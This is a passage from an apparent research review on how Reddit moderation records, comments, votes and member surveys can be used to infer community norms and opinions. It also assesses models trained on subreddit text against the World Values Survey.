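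The trained models may also have had an unfair advantage, because the removed comments span ten months while the comments that stayed up came only from October and November 2016. A model could therefore learn to associate references to later events with removal. "Russian" was a strong sign of removal in r/politics. The researchers attribute this to users accusing each other of being Russian spies, but Russia was also in the news much more after November. The same could be true of some game titles in r/Games. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues warn that such models may learn spurious patterns instead of what moderators intend.

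Their results on criticism of moderators illustrate the difficulty. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the dataset's comments containing the word "mod". This seems to conflict with *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), which calls such removals "extremely rare". In the average community it studied, moderators removed 102 items that did not mention them for every one that did.

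The two findings are compatible because few comments mention moderators. The 90% is also inflated if it comes from the balanced dataset, in which half of the comments were removed. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues put the real share of removed comments at about 5%, or 19 left up for every one removed. For every 90 removed and 10 surviving comments about moderators in the dataset, Reddit would then have 90 removed and 190 surviving, a removal rate of 32%, which is still high but leaves most comments about moderators up.

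Past decisions should help if the rules are incomplete. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using PluRule and two programs, Jev and Laya, which read text as a language model does but choose an answer from a list instead of writing one. One version of the test gave the program a subreddit's rules, and another added the five most similar comments that the subreddit's moderators had already decided on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PluRule's test set.

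| System and information | All comments | Violations (exact rule) | Acceptable comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2, rules and discussion | 57.7 | 43.3 | 72.1 |
| Jev, rules | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |
| Laya, rules | 35.8 | 3.9 | 67.7 |
| Laya, rules and past decisions | 37.1 | 6.3 | 67.9 |

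Adding past decisions to the rules raised Jev's score by about five points, and by 12 points (from 52.7% to 65.1%) in the six subreddits with the most data. Jev scored highest when it could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule from the five earlier cases, but this restriction led it to answer mostly "No rules broken" and miss almost three quarters of the violations. Past decisions barely improved Laya's score on the test set and slightly lowered it in those six subreddits.

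Jev's improvement suggests that moderators' decisions contain information that the rules lack, but it does not show what kind. The earlier cases might show how moderators interpret a vague rule, or only which rules they cite most often. Giving Jev five random decisions from the same subreddit would help distinguish these explanations.

Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, are more optimistic about written rules. They trained models on data from Reddit and from Lemmy, a similar site with public moderation logs, and report that the models worked well on communities and rules that were not in the training data. Both views may be right, because Kim, Beniwal and colleagues estimate that 70% of violations are of widely recognised kinds, such as incivility and spam. A model can therefore do well in an unfamiliar community without learning what is distinctive about it. But a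 researcher comparing communities is mainly interested in those distinctive features.

### Gaps in the record

Uneven records can make communities look different when they are not. Suppose moderators remove 100 insults in each of two forums, but publicly explain half of the removals in one and only 5% in the other. A dataset built from the explanations would contain 50 insults from the first forum and five from the second, although both have the same norm and enforce it equally. PluRule is very uneven in this way. The six largest communities in Mazzoni and Failla's analysis supply 6,371 pairs, nearly half of the benchmark, while the test set has fewer than two pairs per subreddit on average.

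The text of removed comments often disappears too. Most of these studies depend on Pushshift, an archive of Reddit that may lack anything removed before the archive copied it, according to *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025). Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues could not recover another 21,000 removed comments, about half of those they wanted. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset about the effects of moderation, leaves out removed posts because they are inaccessible. Researchers can often still count removals, because the entries themselves mostly survive. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports that only 0.043% of comments from 2006 to early 2016 were missing from the data.

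Counts of removed comments are hard to check. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) compared the archive's counts with public moderation logs for 129 subreddits and found a correlation of about 0.80. This gives the counts some support, but much of the correlation could come from forum size alone, since bigger forums have more removals in any source. The logs also cover only forums that chose to publish them, which excludes r/AskReddit, r/politics and many other large ones.

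Many removals are automated. Reddit states that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, and that automated systems handled 68.6% of these. Moderators write the filters, so an automated removal still reflects what they want to forbid, but a filter that looks for a word will also remove innocent uses of it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could not tell automated removals from manual ones.

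Future moderation records may be even harder to interpret. In 2026 Reddit introduced a tool that uses language models to judge whether a comment breaks the intent of a rule, and moderators can let it remove comments automatically (Android Authority, 2026). Labels from these removals would also be written by a model, so a language model might match them by making the same errors as the tool.

### Whether members agree with their moderators

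Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison of users and moderators in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*. They asked the moderators of 20 large subreddits for access to private moderation records, and only those of r/changemyview agreed to the full request. In 2022, 798 of the forum's users said whether they would remove comments that others had reported for breaking a rule, and whether they thought the moderators would. The study covered 1,876 comments, most of them rated by two people.

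Users liked the rules, with average support between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5. They agreed much less with how moderators applied them. The correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was lowest for the rule that a direct reply must challenge the original poster's view. Users expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under that rule, but the moderators had removed 80%.

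These figures probably exaggerate the conflict between moderators and members. Reported comments are the contested ones, and users disagreed with each other about 30% of them. When four of the forum's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments again, they disagreed with the original decision 26% of the time, compared with 30% for users who rated the same comments. The low correlations may therefore reflect hard cases as much as a divide between the two groups. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and they posted less than the average user, although adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

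Koshy and colleagues cite earlier studies that found different views of whether moderation decisions are fair. On the technology site Slashdot, moderators who reviewed each other's decisions called 92% of them fair. On Reddit, 59.9% of surveyed users who had recently had a post removed considered the removal unfair. The two groups had opposite reasons to be biased, so neither figure measures what ordinary members think.

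r/changemyview also contributes more pairs to PluRule than any other subreddit (1,583). A model that learned to predict its moderators' decisions perfectly would score well on the benchmark, but on reported comments it would often contradict the forum's own users.

Votes also sometimes conflict with removals. Goyal and colleagues' study of 80 subreddits found that humour was one of the most common qualities of highly upvoted comments, yet Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that a group of 22 strictly moderated subreddits removes jokes. The evidence on toxicity is less clear. Moderators almost everywhere remove personal attacks, but in VASTU the more toxic comment was slightly more likely to be the popular one. That dataset may contain few of the worst insults, since moderators would have removed many of them. Approved comments can also resemble removed ones. In an earlier study described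 in *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), the two shared many traits, including insults.

A member can enjoy a joke in r/AskHistorians and still want the moderators to delete it, so votes and removals may both reflect what members want. But rules also change the text researchers use to infer members' opinions. r/AskWomen, for instance, forbids telling other users that their experiences or opinions are wrong. If r/AskMen has no such rule, women will appear to disagree with each other less than men do, even if they disagree just as often. Rules may also affect who is willing to speak, and *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) asked community members about this directly.

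## Surveys of community members

Comments, votes and removals record what some people did in public. To find out whether these records match what members think, researchers have to ask the members. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein did this for political subreddits. The title refers to Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory that people self-silence, or keep quiet for fear of isolation, when they believe the rest of their group disagrees with them. In the theory, their opinion then looks rarer than it is, so even more of them keep quiet.

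### Asking about opinions that people hold back

Opinions that members keep to themselves will be missing from the comments, so Zhao and colleagues could not find their topics by reading the forums. They used a language model to suggest topics and asked members to check them:

1. GPT-4 received the names, descriptions and rules of r/politics and r/worldnews. It proposed 20 topics for each that were likely to divide members, and wrote two opposing viewpoints on each topic.
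2. The researchers dropped seven of the 40 topics because a side was missing, the wording was confusing or the viewpoints were not really opposed.
3. Active members of the two subreddits (46 people) judged whether the rest were relevant, which eliminated three more. The researchers then picked 11 of the remaining 30 at random, including abortion, affirmative action and voter ID laws.
4. Another 63 members saw a chosen topic next to four taken from disputed posts in the same subreddit, and picked the one least likely to appear there. They picked GPT-4's topic 18.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed (20%).

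Human participants answered questions that GPT-4 had written. Each participant named up to three subreddits in which they were active and up to five topics that suited each one. For each topic, they chose which of two viewpoints was closer to their own. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with it and how much they thought most members did, and said whether the subreddit should allow it. They then imagined a post on the topic under which nobody had yet expressed their view, and rated how likely they would be to post their view there from their main account and to upvote it if someone else had posted it.

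The survey produced 906 responses from 125 people, where a response is one person's answers about one topic in one subreddit. Zhao and colleagues analysed 439 of them, from 58 people in twelve subreddits. They removed responses from people who failed attention checks, had no opinion or thought the subreddit should not allow the view. They then dropped subreddits and participants with too few responses. The results therefore cover only opinions that participants considered acceptable in the subreddit.

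### How much people hold back

Participants who thought most members shared their view were likely to post it about half the time. (The paper reports this share as both 52.8% and 47.2%, which add up to 100%, so one is probably the share who would not post.) Those who thought they were in the minority were likely to post only 27.9% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues describe the other 72.1% as silent. Averaged over the topics, people were about twice as likely to post a majority view as a minority one. They were about four times as likely to do so on affirmative action, but slightly more willing to post the minority view on drone warfare.

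The 72.1% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because "silent" means any rating of 4 or less, including the midpoint, "neither likely nor unlikely". By the same standard, roughly half of those in the majority were silent too. Only a quarter of the responses came from people who felt outnumbered, so the figure represents about 110 answers from 42 people.

Each person answered several times, and some people post more than others on any topic. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues used linear mixed-effects models, which estimate a separate baseline for each person and each subreddit:

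willingness to post = general baseline + effect of feeling in the minority + effects of other factors + person's baseline + subreddit's baseline + error

The other factors included how strongly people agreed with the view, how often they usually posted, and their gender, race and party. Feeling in the minority lowered willingness to post by 0.76 points on the seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.14, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But it explains little about who posts, since all the measured factors together accounted for 24% of the variation in the answers. Adding baselines for people and subreddits raised this to 81%, so more than half of the variation came from differences between people and between subreddits that the measured factors didn't capture.

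A further model tested whether the effect differed between communities. In an average subreddit, people were 0.66 points less willing to post a minority view than a majority one. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in subreddits that participants rated one standard deviation more diverse, and 0.31 points larger in those where the share of posts removed by moderators was one standard deviation higher.

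The evidence for the link with strict moderation is weak. It relies on a single removal rate for each of only twelve subreddits, from 16.0% in r/conspiracy to 41.5% in r/changemyview. Neither link was statistically significant when the researchers used a model designed for ratings on a scale (p = 0.11 for both). They also measured moderation by the number of subscribers per moderator, and people held back more where that number was higher. The paper presents this as matching the main result, but it suggests the opposite, that less moderation goes with more silence.

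People may hold back because they fear disapproval. For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues interviewed twenty Reddit users about discussions of gun policy. The users hesitated to contradict a group's norms because they feared downvotes. Some found it freeing to use a pseudonym, but others worried about reprisals from strangers.

The actual penalty for dissent may be small, at least when the dissent is mild. Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, studied regulars of four partisan subreddits who also wrote in r/changemyview. Compared with similar members who did not write there, they linked to less one-sided news, and their comments in their home subreddits received 2.5% to 19.2% fewer net upvotes. The smallest difference, in r/Conservative, could be due to chance.

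Self-silencing seems to affect votes less than comments, probably because nobody can see who voted. Zhao and colleagues' participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of the views they thought popular and 65.4% of those they thought unpopular. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other factors (p = 0.07). Votes could therefore represent members more accurately than comments do, but only if someone has posted the minority view.

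### Members and content in r/politics

Zhao and colleagues also compared the political leaning of posts in r/politics with that of the subreddit's members. They surveyed 550 people on Prolific, of whom 218 said they were active in the subreddit and passed a short quiz about it. Of this group, 58.6% described themselves as liberal. The researchers then took 50,000 posts from 2022 and 2023. Every post in r/politics must link to an article from an approved news outlet, so they classified the posts by their outlets' ratings on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the leaning of news sources. The site had rated the outlets for 59.1% of the links, and 74.4% of those links led to liberal outlets.

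The 16-point difference is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, since the survey's margin of error is about 6.5 points. But an outlet's leaning is a poor measure of a poster's opinion. A conservative who wants to discuss a court ruling may well link to CNN. Efstratiou, using different outlet ratings, found that eight of the twelve most-visited US news outlets lean left, three are in the centre and only Fox leans right. People who picked from those twelve at random would appear to be two-thirds left-leaning, whatever they believed. The comparison shows that the links in r/politics lean further left than its members, but not that conservatives there keep quiet.

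### How silence changes a contrast

Suppose 60% of a community's members hold the majority view, and members in the minority post half as often as the others. For every 100 members, the majority writes 60 comments and the minority 40 × 1/2 = 20, so 60 of the 80 comments, or 75%, support the majority view. In general, if p is the true share of the majority and s is how often a minority member posts relative to a majority member:

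visible share = p / (p + (1 − p)s)

If 60% of members in one community and 40% in another favour a policy, support in the comments might be 75% in the first and 25% in the second. A researcher who compares the comments would then find a gap of 50 points, although the members differ by only 20.

The example is illustrative and was not fitted to the r/politics data, though its numbers are similar. It concerns comments that state an opinion, while the r/politics figures concern links to news outlets. It also assumes members know which side is in the majority.

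Zhao and colleagues' participants said they would post at rates that give a similar result. If 52.8% of the majority and 27.9% of the minority post, a true majority of 60% would make up 74% of those posting, or 72% if the correct figure for the majority is 47.2%. If the same members only upvoted existing comments, at the rates they reported, the majority would account for 66% of the upvotes. The gap between two communities with opposite majorities would then be 31 points, instead of the 48 or 44 points based on posting.

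If the majority in both communities gives the same answer, self-silencing can instead shrink the gap between them, as other biases towards that answer do. For example, true shares of 90% and 60% could appear as 95% and 75%.

None of this changes a label that records only the majority view, because the larger side remains larger. The exception is when members misjudge which side is larger. If 60% of a forum's members wrongly believe they are outnumbered and post half as often as the other 40%, they will write only 43% of the comments, and the label will record the minority view.

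Members may also stay silent more in some forums than in others, in which case comparing forums will not cancel out the effect of silence. Participants were 1.5 points less willing to post a minority view than a majority one in r/politics, and 0.9 points less willing in r/conservative. The samples are too small to tell whether that difference is real. A survey taken at one time also cannot show a spiral, in which silence today causes more silence later.

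### A few people write most of the comments

Even members who feel free to speak do so at very different rates. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted every comment on Reddit in each month of 2021. The most active 20% of commenters wrote 84% of the comments, or 21 times as many per person as the rest. About half the commenters wrote just one comment in a month.

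Differences in how often people comment can reverse a majority label. Suppose 70% of the most active fifth of a forum's commenters favour a policy, but only 40% of the rest do. Support among commenters is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. If the most active fifth write 84% of the comments, support across comments is 0.84 × 70% + 0.16 × 40% = 65%. Very active people may well hold different political opinions from others. *Personal Narratives Empower Politically Disinclined Individuals to Engage in Political Discussions* (2025) cites Krupnikov and Ryan's finding that a small, "deeply involved" minority dominates political discussion online.

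The concentration also increases with forum size, so it will not cancel out when researchers compare large and small forums. By Machado and colleagues' formula, a subreddit with U commenters has about U + 0.33 × U^1.27 comments a month. That is 2.1 comments per person in a subreddit with 100 commenters and 5.0 in one with 10,000, and a small core writes most of the extra comments. Researchers can reduce the problem by sampling one comment per user on each topic, so that the text represents commenters instead of comments. But some commenters are barely members. In r/antiwork, most people who stopped commenting between October 2021 and January 2022 had only ever written one comment, according to *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022).

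Sampling by user still misses lurkers, whom Machado and colleagues could not count. A common rule of thumb holds that 90% of an online community only reads, 9% contributes a little and 1% creates most of the new content. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, relies on this rule when it calls its measures of inequality a lower bound. *Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) cautions that the figures may not be exact. It also cites a survey in which lurkers' main reasons for not posting included having no need to and wanting to learn the group's norms first. If those reasons are unrelated to members' opinions, a forum's posts can represent its members fairly even when many of them lurk.

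### People who write in both communities

A community contrast treats two forums as two groups of people, but some people belong to both. The available counts suggest that few write in both forums about the same subject:

| Forums | Subject | People who wrote in both |
|---|---|---|
| r/news and r/politics | Climate | 1,492 (6.5% of those who wrote in either) |
| r/collapse and r/politics | Climate | 565 (1.8% of those who wrote in either) |
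| r/conspiracy and r/worldnews | Covid-19 vaccines | 91 (2.2% of one forum's users and 1.6% of the other's) |

The climate figures come from *Modeling the Impact of Group Interactions on Climate-related Opinion Change in Reddit* (2025), and the vaccine figures from *Characterizing Discourse about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). The percentages depend on the denominator, so the 1,492 people in the first row are 6.5% of everyone who wrote in either forum but 14% of those who wrote in r/politics.

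Overlap is larger over longer periods and more subjects. Between 2016 and 2019, 799,000 different people wrote in the four partisan subreddits that Efstratiou studied, but the separate counts for each subreddit add up to 939,000. Between 6% and 18% of these people must therefore have written in more than one subreddit. Many of them probably wrote in both r/Conservative and r/The_Donald, which are on the same political side.

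People who post in two forums make them look more alike if they say the same thing in both, and more different if they give each opinion only where they expect agreement. In the extreme case, two forums with the same members could appear to be opposites if everyone gave conservative opinions in one and liberal opinions in the other. A few of Zhao and colleagues' participants were more willing to post a view in a subreddit where they thought most members shared it. Others did the reverse in r/changemyview and r/conspiracy, where dissent may be more welcome. With only a few percent of members in both forums, neither habit can explain much of a large difference between them.

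Because memberships overlap, a single subreddit may not be the right group to study. For *Community Archetypes*, Prinster, Smith and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 researchers who study Reddit. These researchers typically saw subreddits as groups with a shared interest, not all of which count as communities. The paper also cites evidence that most users feel a stronger sense of community across several subreddits. A parent who reads r/Parenting, a forum for her city and another for her profession may not think of r/Parenting as a group whose norms she shares.

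### What members say they value

The largest survey of this kind covers far more communities, but asks about the forums themselves instead of political opinions. *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits. Members ranked nine values by importance, including content quality, safety from harassment, and democracy (members' say in moderators' decisions). They also rated how well the subreddit did on each value and said whether it should change. The nine values came mainly from an earlier survey, *Making Online Communities ‘Better’* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff), which asked 212 people to describe in their own words what they wanted from their communities.

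Members usually ranked quality highest, and size and democracy lowest. Communities also differed in ways that fit their purposes. Trustworthiness ranked 2.6 places higher in news forums than in meme forums, and inclusion ranked 1.2 places higher in forums for groups such as teenagers than in forums for sharing pictures and videos.

Members of the same subreddit disagreed almost as much as if they had answered at random. A member's ranking of safety differed from the subreddit's average by 1.97 places, and rankings of the other values by 1.74 places. Random rankings of the nine values would have differed by an average of about 2.2 places. Some of the agreement within subreddits must also be common to most of Reddit, since quality ranked high nearly everywhere. This is a problem for Lin and Wei's premise that members of a community largely share values. However, people who rank values differently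 may still agree on particular questions, such as whether an insult is acceptable.

Weld and colleagues also found that safety ranked first in 171 subreddits and last in 176. Many of these rankings probably come from one or two respondents each, because only 404 subreddits had at least three.

Moderators and other members differed most over democracy. Both groups wanted more on average, but the increase moderators wanted was less than half as large (0.15 versus 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1). Removal records therefore come from people who differ from other members on how much say members should have.

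Weld and colleagues tested whether public data could replace their survey. They tried to distinguish communities in the top quarter on a value from those in the bottom quarter, using features such as a subreddit's age, size and number of rules. The average AUROC was 0.667, where guessing gives 0.5. Their model predicted the importance of trust well (0.92) but did no better than guessing on safety. None of the features measured what people wrote, so the results do not show how well labels based on comments would perform.

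Votes may not reveal these values either. Goyal and colleagues found humour and relatability in popular comments across most subreddits, but neither is among the nine values. Members may regard a good joke as quality content, or they may upvote things they don't consider important to the community.

### Who answers the surveys

Surveys of members have a selection problem because people choose whether to answer. Weld and colleagues recruited through advertisements on Reddit, private messages, messages to moderators and a subreddit for finding survey participants. Reddit did not let them advertise to members of pornographic and other controversial communities. Who responds can affect the results, since people who had joined Reddit within the past year rated their communities' trustworthiness 0.74 points higher, on an 11-point scale, than people who had been there for at least five years.

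Zhao and colleagues recruited US adults on Prolific and could not check their Reddit accounts. Their screening quiz showed three headlines and asked which ones belonged in the participant's subreddit. One version for r/politics had two headlines about American politics and one about the Finnish presidential election. Someone who had never opened r/politics could pass by knowing that it covers US politics. Some "active members" may therefore have been occasional visitors, both in the main survey and in the r/politics comparison.

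The participants also reported what they would do in an imagined situation. People may overstate their willingness to speak up, or may say they would stay silent but then post when a real comment annoys them. Zhao and colleagues suggest linking answers to people's actual comments and votes. Their choice of political forums also limits the results, because the theory applies to morally charged subjects. Members of r/AskBaking, for example, may have no reason to hide their opinions.

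With 58 people spread over twelve subreddits, the survey can estimate how people behave on average across political forums, but not what the members of any one forum think. Checking a difference between two communities takes more respondents. If 60% of one community and 40% of another agree with a statement, a researcher needs about 95 members from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many is feasible for a few important questions in a few communities, but not for every question in STEER-BENCH.

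### Working with communities

Researchers can involve a community in deciding what its norms are, instead of surveying a sample. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that members help to design, test and correct AI systems as partners. The paper does not test this approach. Many of its examples are hypothetical, though they draw on real communities.

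Researchers would start with documents the community has already written, such as its rules, guides and feature requests. r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview have also published guidelines for researchers. Reading these documents first spares members from explaining the basics, and Zent and colleagues regard them as a legitimate substitute for consultation if members can see and contest them. However, moderators write many of these documents, and members can support a rule but disagree with how moderators apply it, as in r/changemyview.

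Members would then discuss a model's answers where they normally discuss the forum itself. A hypothetical case involves Project Sidewalk, whose volunteers identify obstacles for people with limited mobility. A model rates how serious each obstacle is, and some members keep changing its ratings of uneven pavements. The researchers learn from the discussion that these members use different mobility devices, so they consider giving each obstacle several ratings. A vote would have produced one rating and hidden the reason for the disagreement. A discussion in r/AskMen could similarly establish whether the label "the man should pay" describes what members do or what they approve of.

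Judging a model's answers can also change people's standards, so members would update their guides as they went along. Each label would then have a date and a history, so researchers could see when a norm had changed.

Zent and colleagues acknowledge that the approach does not suit every community. Some have no tradition of discussing how they are run, and some have banned surveys after too many requests from researchers. Communities must be free to decline, and researchers should still pay enthusiastic members where appropriate. The approach would also be hard to apply to thousands of subreddits at once, and the main advantage of labels computed from comments and votes is that they work at that scale.

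Open discussion also favours organisers and active members over lurkers, a limitation noted in the paper, and it exposes people to the same pressure that made Zhao and colleagues' participants hold back. A researcher could reduce this pressure by first surveying members privately and then presenting the results at the start of the discussion. Members who had assumed they were alone in their views would know how many others agreed before deciding whether to speak.

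## Comparisons with surveys of whole populations

Even a perfect survey of r/AskWomen's members would describe only women who use Reddit and chose to join that forum. Researchers who want a model to answer as "women", "conservatives" or "parents" also need the forum's members to resemble that population. They can check this by comparing Reddit's users, or models trained on Reddit text, with surveys of the general public.

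### Who uses Reddit

Twenty-six percent of American adults use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), which surveyed 5,022 people. About 40% of college graduates use it, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Adults under 30 are much more likely to use it than older adults. Men are more likely to use it than women, and Democrats are more likely to use it than Republicans.

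Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found similar patterns in data from the American National Election Studies. In 2024, Reddit's users leaned towards the Democrats more than those of most other large platforms, though less than in 2020. Only X, formerly Twitter, had a more male audience. People under 30 made up a smaller share of Reddit's users in 2024 than in 2020, so comments from the two years may come from somewhat different mixes of people.

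Most of Reddit's users live outside the United States. In the third quarter of 2025, 51.6 million of its 116 million daily users (44%) were American, according to BestMediaInfo's *Reddit Q3 ad revenue rises 74% to $549 million*. Over the previous year, the number of users grew by 7% in the United States and 31% elsewhere. A label from r/AskMen may therefore describe neither American men nor men in general.

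Daily users are also a much broader group than forum members, because they include people who follow a link from a search engine, read one thread and leave. Rijo reports that Reddit warned in October 2026 that its daily user count could fall by more than a tenth by year-end if search engines kept sending fewer visitors. The demographics of "Reddit users" could then change without any forum losing a regular member.

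### The limits of reweighting

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a forum's members but only 40% of the population, and that 70% of the forum's graduates and 50% of its other members favour a policy. Support in the forum is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

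The second figure is right if graduates in the forum hold the same opinions as graduates elsewhere, and the same is true of the other members. In general:

error after reweighting = sum over groups of (group's share of the population) × (m − μ)

Here m is the share of the forum's members in a group who are in favour, and μ is the share of everyone in that group who is in favour. Reweighting corrects the sizes of the groups but doesn't change the difference between m and μ within any group.

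Those differences can be large when people join a forum because they care about its subject. Suppose 30% of adults who have chosen not to have children feel strongly about children in restaurants, and 90% of that group favour a ban. Of the other 70%, who care less, 40% favour a ban. Overall support is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. If those who feel strongly are ten times as likely to join r/childfree, they make up 81% of its members, and support in the forum is also 81%. If these figures hold at every age, in both sexes and at every level of education, reweighting by those traits leaves support in the forum at 81%.

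If the figures for parents are the mirror image of those above, 45% of all parents favour a ban but only 19% of r/Parenting's members do. The gap between the forums is then 61 points, although the gap between the populations is only 10.

Reweighting by strength of feeling would solve the problem in this example. But the researcher would have to know how strongly each member feels, and would need a population survey to find out how common strong feelings are. Even ordinary demographic weights are hard to apply to users with pseudonyms.

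Two surveys of Reddit use show that large differences can remain after weighting. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* reports that 45% of US adults used the site in the summer of 2025, 19 points more than Pew's figure. Both organisations weighted their samples by sex, race and education, among other traits, and Verasight's margin of error was only 3.1 points. One likely reason for the gap is that Verasight recruits some of its panel online, and people who join online panels probably use more websites than others of the same age and education. Pew contacted people by post and let them answer by web, mail or phone. Other differences in method may also have contributed.

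Large weights also make an estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 commenters are over 65, compared with a fifth of the population. Each older commenter then gets a weight of 10 and each younger one a weight of about 0.82. The effective sample size is 377, and the estimate for everybody over 65 depends on 20 people.

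Weights based on users' characteristics also fail to correct for how much each user writes. Törnberg estimated the balance of Democratic and Republican voters among users, visits and posts on Twitter and Facebook, using people's own reports of how often they visited and posted about politics. In 2020, the share of Twitter posts from Democrats was about 45 percentage points higher than the share from Republicans. By 2024, slightly more posts came from Republicans, although the site still had slightly more Democratic users. On both sites, people whose feelings about the two parties differed most posted most about politics. The election survey had no question about how often people post on Reddit, so the pattern there may differ.

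In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied a forum that might represent a different kind of population, the users of a product. They analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming attached to it, rose steadily after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But in OpenAI's own data, companionship and social or emotional issues accounted for 1.9% of messages.

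A forum can reveal a change in a population without showing how common something is, because people post about what they find new or moving. Posts about programming became rarer in r/ChatGPT, probably because using ChatGPT for it had become routine. Dai and colleagues call the forum's posters a "highly-imperfect proxy" for all users, and weighting them by demographics would not convert the share of posts into the share of use. Still, their method could have detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

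### Reddit-trained models and the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on particular subreddits with the populations those subreddits might represent. The models came from OpinionGPT (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), which uses a small language model, Phi-3-mini, with a separate set of fine-tuned weights for each group. The training data came from "Ask" forums such as r/AskWomen, r/AskConservatives, r/AskAGerman and r/AskOldPeople, with 10,000 to 20,000 examples from each. Akbik is also an author of the 2026 paper, so the researchers had no obvious reason to be biased against OpinionGPT.

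The alternative was persona prompting, which means telling an unmodified Phi-3 to answer as, for example, "a person that identifies as female". The researchers tested both methods on ten groups and 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey whose seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2020. Each model answered each question 500 times, half the time with the answer options in reverse order.

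Williams and colleagues measured the distance between the models' answers and people's. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the shares of "yes" answers. If 60% of women answer "yes" and the model does so 40% of the time, the distance is 0.2. On questions with a scale, it also depends on how far apart the answers are on that scale, with a maximum of 1.

The average distance from the survey's answers was 0.198 for OpinionGPT and 0.219 for persona prompting, equivalent to errors of about 20 and 22 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. OpinionGPT was closer to the survey than the unmodified model for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting for eight of them. This is evidence that training on the forums' text can move a model's answers towards those of the wider population, though the answers from both methods are still far from the survey's.

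Some of OpinionGPT's advantage may come from giving more varied answers. A higher temperature setting makes a model's answers more random. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced OpinionGPT's average distance from 0.223 to 0.198, an improvement larger than the gap between the two methods. Randomness helps because members of real groups disagree, and persona prompting produced too little disagreement. Phi-3 gave the same answer all 500 times to 17 of the questions when answering as a liberal. OpinionGPT did this on six questions for liberals, but for many groups it produced more disagreement than the survey found. The paper does not report whether the model trained on r/AskWomen matches women better than it matches men, which would be a simple check.

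Reversing the order of the options also changed the average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, as much as the remaining distance from the survey. Williams and colleagues used both orders equally often, which cancels the bias on average, but answers that depend on the order of the options are still poor evidence about groups such as women or Germans.

The survey groups also correspond only loosely to the forums. r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives are largely about American politics, whereas the survey's "liberals" are people in any country who placed themselves at 1, 2 or 3 on a ten-point left-right scale. A poor match could mean that liberals on Reddit differ from other American liberals, or only that American liberals differ from the left elsewhere.

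### Why matching each answer is not enough

A model can match a population's percentages on every survey question and still misrepresent which views people hold together. Suppose half of a population supports only higher taxes and the other half supports only stricter immigration rules. A model that answers "yes" to each question half the time, independently, gets both percentages right. But a quarter of the people it simulates will support both policies and another quarter will support neither, although no real person does either. A party that used the model to test a manifesto with both policies would wrongly expect 25% of people to support both.

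Williams and colleagues could not test for this in individuals, because no simulated person answered more than one question. Instead, they checked whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another. The invented example below shows how a model can get this pattern wrong while making only small errors. The figures are the percentage of each group that answers "yes".

| Group | Question 1, survey | Question 2, survey | Question 1, model | Question 2, model |
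|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

The model's average error is only 3.3 points, but groups that agree more with the first statement agree more with the second in the survey (a correlation of 1) and less with it in the model (a correlation of −1).

The researchers used the ten groups' average answers to calculate such correlations for every pair of the 175 questions with ordered answers. They then measured how well each method's 15,225 correlations matched the survey's, and repeated the comparison for pairs of broad topics, such as religion and trust. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

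| Source of answers | Match for pairs of questions | Match for pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Survey answers shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

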